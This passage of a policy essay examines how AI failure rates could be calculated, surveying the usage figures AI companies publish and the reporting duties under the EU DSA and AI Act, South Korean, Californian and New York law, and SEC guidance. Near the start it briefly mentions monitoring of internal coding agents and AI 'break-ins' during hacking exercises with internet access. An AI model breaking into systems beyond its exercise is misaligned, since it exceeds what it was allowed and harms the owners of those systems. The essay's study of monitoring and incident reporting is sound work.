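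If incidents rise much faster than every plausible measure of use, the failure rate has risen whichever measure is right, provided that people did not get better at finding failures. For example, if incidents rose tenfold while those measures grew between 1.5-fold and 4.6-fold, the rate rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.7, depending on the measure.

A denominator matters most when the failure count is zero. LLMBase reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of highest-level alerts is a thousand times lower if the monitor read 10 million conversations than if it read 10,000. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI similarly cautioned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across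 settings".

Severe failures are few enough to list one by one, with the cause of each. The list is much more useful if the company also gives the number of runs in which the same failure could have happened. For Anthropic's break-ins, that would be the number of hacking exercises that had a working internet connection. Common failures, such as wrong answers, are too numerous to list, so a rate is the only practical measure, even if the number of messages used to calculate it is uncertain by a factor of two.

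## What providers publish and what the law requires

Most denominators for AI failure rates come from figures that companies chose to announce. The table lists the most recent figure of each kind from six American companies, with its date and source. A dash means no such figure appears to be public.

| Company | Users | Messages | Tokens | Agent actions | Use of one model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
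| OpenAI | ChatGPT, weekly: December 2026, press briefing | daily total: August 2025, announcement | API, per minute: March 2026, company website | share of turns that use a tool: June 2026, research paper | share of users choosing GPT-4o: January 2026, company website |
| Google | Gemini app, monthly: October 2026, earnings slides | – | API, per minute: October 2026, quarterly results | – | Gemini 4 Neon, API tokens: December 2026, company statement |
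| Anthropic | – | – | – | shares within a sample of tool calls: February 2026, research post | – |
| Microsoft | Copilot, monthly: October 2025, earnings call | – | Foundry, per year: mid-2025, earnings call | – | – |
| Meta | Meta AI, monthly: October 2025, earnings call | – | – | – | – |
| xAI | Grok, monthly: figure for March 2026, parent company's share-offering filing | – | – | – | – |

Companies announce user counts more readily than any other measure of use. Only Google has regularly reported the same measure, giving its API token rate for each of the last five quarters. None of the six companies has published a message total in the past year, or the total number of actions its agents take.

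### Why companies publish so little

Companies seldom explain why they leave a figure out, so we have to infer the reasons from what they do publish.

Marketing explains much of the pattern, since a company can stop announcing a count once the count stops growing. Companies also decide how much to explain about their figures. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026), OpenAI did not say how it compared ChatGPT's search volume with Google's. OpenAI also releases detailed percentages through OpenAI Signals, but not totals. For example, Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data* that, in the October release, about one in five consumer messages is now a request for information.

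Competition is a better explanation for the missing token counts. If Anthropic published its token count, rivals could divide its revenue by that number and learn the average price its customers pay. Google risks less by publishing its API token count, because Alphabet reports revenue for its cloud business as a whole and not for these APIs.

Privacy explains only some of the gaps in what providers publish. Nobody can learn anything about an individual user from a monthly total of messages. Privacy is at risk when a company breaks the total down into small groups or links one person's activity across devices and accounts. Privacy is therefore a good reason to be careful with counts of people and tasks, but it does little to justify withholding a count of answers.

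### The EU's count of monthly users

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, requires these services to publish their average monthly users in the EU. Under Article 24(2), they must do so at least every six months, averaging over the previous six months. This applies even to services below 45 million users (about 10% of the EU's population), the threshold at which the European Commission can designate a service as "very large" and impose further duties.

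OpenAI publishes the count for ChatGPT's search features:

- For the six months to 30 September 2025, it was 120.4 million, according to Euronews (2025).
- By the time of the Commission's decision in August 2026, OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, as Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, reports.
- For the six months to 30 September 2026, it was 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

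The latest count is about four times the threshold and 54% higher than a year earlier. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The extra duties apply by January 2027 and include assessing and reducing risks to minors, mental well-being and elections, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Article 42 of the Digital Services Act will then require OpenAI to report its monthly users for each EU country.

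The law counts someone as an active user of a search engine if they submitted a query and saw information that the search engine had indexed. A person who spends the month asking ChatGPT for help with essays, without triggering a web search, doesn't count. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call the search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU audience, and say it remains open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself.

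The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) gives non-binding advice on some problems that make companies' user counts hard to interpret. Someone who uses a service on a phone and a laptop should count once, where possible. Visitors who haven't logged in count too, and a company may leave out bots if it can identify them. But the Digital Services Act neither requires nor permits companies to track people to avoid double counting, so some duplicates will remain.

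We can turn the count into person-time:

185.6 million × 6 months = 1.1 billion person-months

If false information in a search answer seriously harmed one user per ten million person-months, we would expect about 111 cases in the EU in that half-year. OpenAI warns against using the figure for anything except compliance with the DSA, but it is the best-defined public count of ChatGPT use because the period, region and qualifying action are all known. Its main weakness as a measure of growth is that OpenAI could raise it by having ChatGPT search the web to answer more questions, even with no new users.

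Designation also lets researchers vetted by the authorities request data under Article 40(4) to help them study serious risks to society. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using this right to study Google's AI Overviews. A researcher studying false health advice in ChatGPT could ask how many health-related search answers it gave each month, though OpenAI might object that this would reveal trade secrets.

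### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI models directly, and it treats widespread use as a source of risk but does not require companies to count it regularly. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also add a model after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, two of which concern reach. Under the first, a model is presumed to have a high impact once a company has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The second is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

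"Made available" measures access, so a business that registers but never sends a request still counts. Neither criterion is likely to matter for the largest companies, because their models pass the training threshold anyway. The criteria also do not require companies to publish user numbers.

The Act's documentation duties mainly concern how a company built a model and what the model is for. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice published by the European Commission. Its safety chapter requires signatories to describe how a model has been used and how they expect people to use it. The chapter also lists the number of business users and end-users among the factors that can increase risk, but it doesn't require a count of requests, or of users for each version. Signatories include the description in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such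 models, and the public sees at most a summary.

Companies must also report serious incidents. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track them and tell the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Code sets deadlines for the first report:

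| Incident in which the model was involved | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 |

The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. The company can leave its analysis of the cause to later reports. The Code also calls for patterns in monitoring data, such as near misses, but not for the amount of use in which the incident happened.

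A separate duty covers high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical devices. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, it will apply to one group of these systems from 2 December 2027 and to the other from 2 August 2028.

### South Korea and the American states

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires some foreign companies to appoint a legal representative in the country, based partly on how many users they have. Under its enforcement decree, a company without a Korean office must appoint one if it passes any of three thresholds: 1 trillion won in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year. Companies near the user threshold therefore have to count their daily users, but this produces no regular public figure. A product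 with 1.5 million weekly users in Korea could fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how often they use it.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Starting in 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming the companies. SB 53 doesn't require usage counts with any of these reports. This omission matters most for internal use, because outsiders have almost no other information about it.

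New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish yearly reports. As in California, the reporting requirement does not provide the usage totals needed to calculate failure rates.

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs over many conversations. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the state will post the data online. Suppose one app with ten million users reports 2,000 referrals and another with 500,000 users reports 500. The second app made five times as many referrals per user, but its users aren't necessarily in more danger, because an app that detects suicidal messages better will refer more people.

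### Proposals in Congress and voluntary commitments

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three major proposals were pending on 4 December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, neither of which requires knowing how much people use a model. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside the companies, where they might have access to usage records.

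Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. An auditor could check a company's counts of use and failures against its logs, but only if those standards make this part of the job.

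### What securities rules add

US securities law governs what companies tell investors, including usage figures. In January 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance on business metrics such as daily and monthly active users. A company that gives such a metric should define it, explain the calculation and say why the metric is useful to investors. If the company changes its method, it should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how the change affects the numbers.

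Under this guidance, a listed company that merged the user counts of two products, as OpenAI did with Codex and ChatGPT Work in July 2026, would have good reason to show how much of the increase came from the merger. Investors and anyone calculating failure rates could then tell growth in users apart from the effect of the new definition.

The guidance doesn't oblige a company to report any particular metric. Anthropic's share-offering filing gives no token total, and SpaceX's doesn't fully explain its count of Grok users. Once listed, companies must file reports every quarter, and shareholders can sue over misleading numbers. SEC staff can also ask a company why it leaves out a metric that its managers rely on. But these rules are meant to protect investors, so they are unlikely to lead companies to publish a count of irreversible tool calls or separate figures for each model version.

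### Failure counts and use counts rarely meet

| Rule | Failures reported | Use reported | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 24(2) | none | average monthly EU users, every six months | the public |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | serious incidents | no regular count | the AI Office and national authorities |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, foreign companies | none | whether a company passes a threshold | the government |
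| California's SB 53 | critical safety incidents | none | the state, with a yearly public summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | safety incidents | none | the state, with a yearly public report |
| California's SB 243 | none, but crisis referrals | none | the public |
| SEC guidance on metrics | none | whatever the company chooses to report | the public |

EU regulators will have counts of incidents and users, but they can't divide one by the other to get a valid rate, because the two cover different things. Suppose the AI Office receives three reports of deaths involving ChatGPT in a half-year. Dividing by 1.1 billion person-months gives 2.7 deaths per billion person-months, but the user count includes only people who used search, and the deaths may have followed ordinary conversations. The user count also covers one service, while the incident reports concern a model that may run in many products.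 To calculate a valid rate, the regulator would have to ask OpenAI how many people in the EU used that model, with or without search.

### Airlines and self-driving cars

US airlines report their departures, seats and passengers to the Department of Transportation every month, for each route and type of aircraft, under Part 241 of its regulations. The NTSB investigates accidents separately, but it can calculate accident rates because both agencies use the same units and calendar. The breakdown by aircraft is the closest parallel to what AI lacks. It lets analysts calculate an accident rate for one type of aircraft, as separate usage counts for each model version would let them calculate a failure rate for one version.

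Self-driving cars show the difference a denominator makes. From 2015, California's Department of Motor Vehicles published yearly reports in which companies testing these cars gave the miles they drove autonomously and the number of disengagements, when a test driver had to take over or the system gave up control. Anyone could use these figures to calculate the number of disengagements per mile.

The resulting rates were still hard to compare. Companies judged for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety, and a mile on an empty suburban road is easier than a mile in the centre of San Francisco. The reports also left out miles from commercial driverless services because they covered only testing. AI companies' failure rates per message would be similarly hard to compare if one company's users asked mostly about recipes and another's about medicines.

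The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, took the other approach. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, but not the miles driven. A company with many cars on the road can therefore report the most crashes even if its cars are the safest. Some companies, such as Waymo, publish their mileage, but researchers can't calculate a crash rate for those that don't. The state incident laws for AI will similarly produce counts of incidents without counts of use.

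### Proposals for reporting use

The most detailed proposal comes from a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, would have every sizeable company that offers a general-purpose model report three numbers for each model every month:

1. registered users who sent the model more than a set number of requests through an app or website
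2. internet addresses that did the same without logging in
3. users who sent more than a set number of requests through the API.

A regulator would then add up the reports for each model. Röttger and colleagues argue that outsiders can't measure a model's use themselves, because downloads and online mentions don't measure use, and people who answer surveys often don't know which model they are using, let alone which version.

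Their design also covers software that sits between a model and its users. Suppose a shop's chatbot has 40,000 customers and sends all their questions through one API account. The model's developer would report one user and the chatbot's host would report 40,000, for a total of 40,001. But the host reports only if its user count passes the reporting threshold. They expect that threshold to be in the thousands, which would cover hundreds of companies.

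The study defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This suits its main concern, the gradual effect of a biased model on what millions of people believe. The definition works less well for AI Overviews, because someone who types a search doesn't necessarily mean to ask a model anything. Reach also doesn't measure the number of answers or agent actions. The study leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

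Strauss and O'Reilly propose that AI companies disclose their token counts, and their revenue and cost per token, in public company filings. If the companies separated output tokens from input tokens, these figures would help estimate costs and the rates of failures that can happen anywhere in a text.

Neither proposal covers every kind of failure. A report designed for calculating failure rates would also need, for each model version each month, the number of answers to people, API requests, output tokens, tool calls and users, and the share of requests that came from agents. A company running ten versions would report 720 numbers a year.

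#### Cost

Companies already log requests and tokens to bill their customers, and Röttger and colleagues expect little extra cost once a reporting system is running. Companies may still object to the cost, but the objection is weak for requests, tokens and tool calls. It is stronger for tasks, because an API provider often can't tell which requests belong together, and for consequential actions, because someone has to decide which calls could do damage. A first version of the rules could leave out tasks and consequential actions.

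#### Trade secrets

Publishing usage figures for each version would show rivals which models customers prefer. To avoid this, companies could report exact numbers to a regulator and publish only a range. If the public knew that a version handled between 2 and 4 billion requests, an estimate of 2.8 billion would be wrong by a factor of at most about 1.4, which is small compared with the uncertainty in most rates of rare failures.

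Another answer is to delay publication. US airline rules hold back detailed figures on international routes for some months. A similar delay would protect AI companies better than it protects airlines, because a rival gains little from knowing how popular a retired model was. But some versions last only eight or nine weeks, so the figures would come too late to forecast their failures. They would still help researchers calculate past failure rates and check earlier forecasts.

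#### Privacy

Totals of answers and tool calls contain no personal data, but counting people is harder. The study's proposal uses internet addresses to count people who haven't logged in, and EU law can treat these addresses as personal data. The count would also be inexact, because a household may share one address and one person may use several in a month. Regulators could accept this error, as the Commission does under the DSA, and use the number of answers to calculate rates for failures that don't build up in a person over time.

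#### Padding the denominator

Publishing failure rates would give companies a reason to inflate their usage counts. If regulators judged a company by failures per request, it could split each answer into three requests and cut its rate by two-thirds without preventing any failures. Requiring companies to report several counts makes this easier to spot, because splitting answers into more requests would raise the request count but not the number of users or answers. Auditors could also compare the reported requests and tokens with billing records, where inflating the count would mean charging customers for use that never happened.
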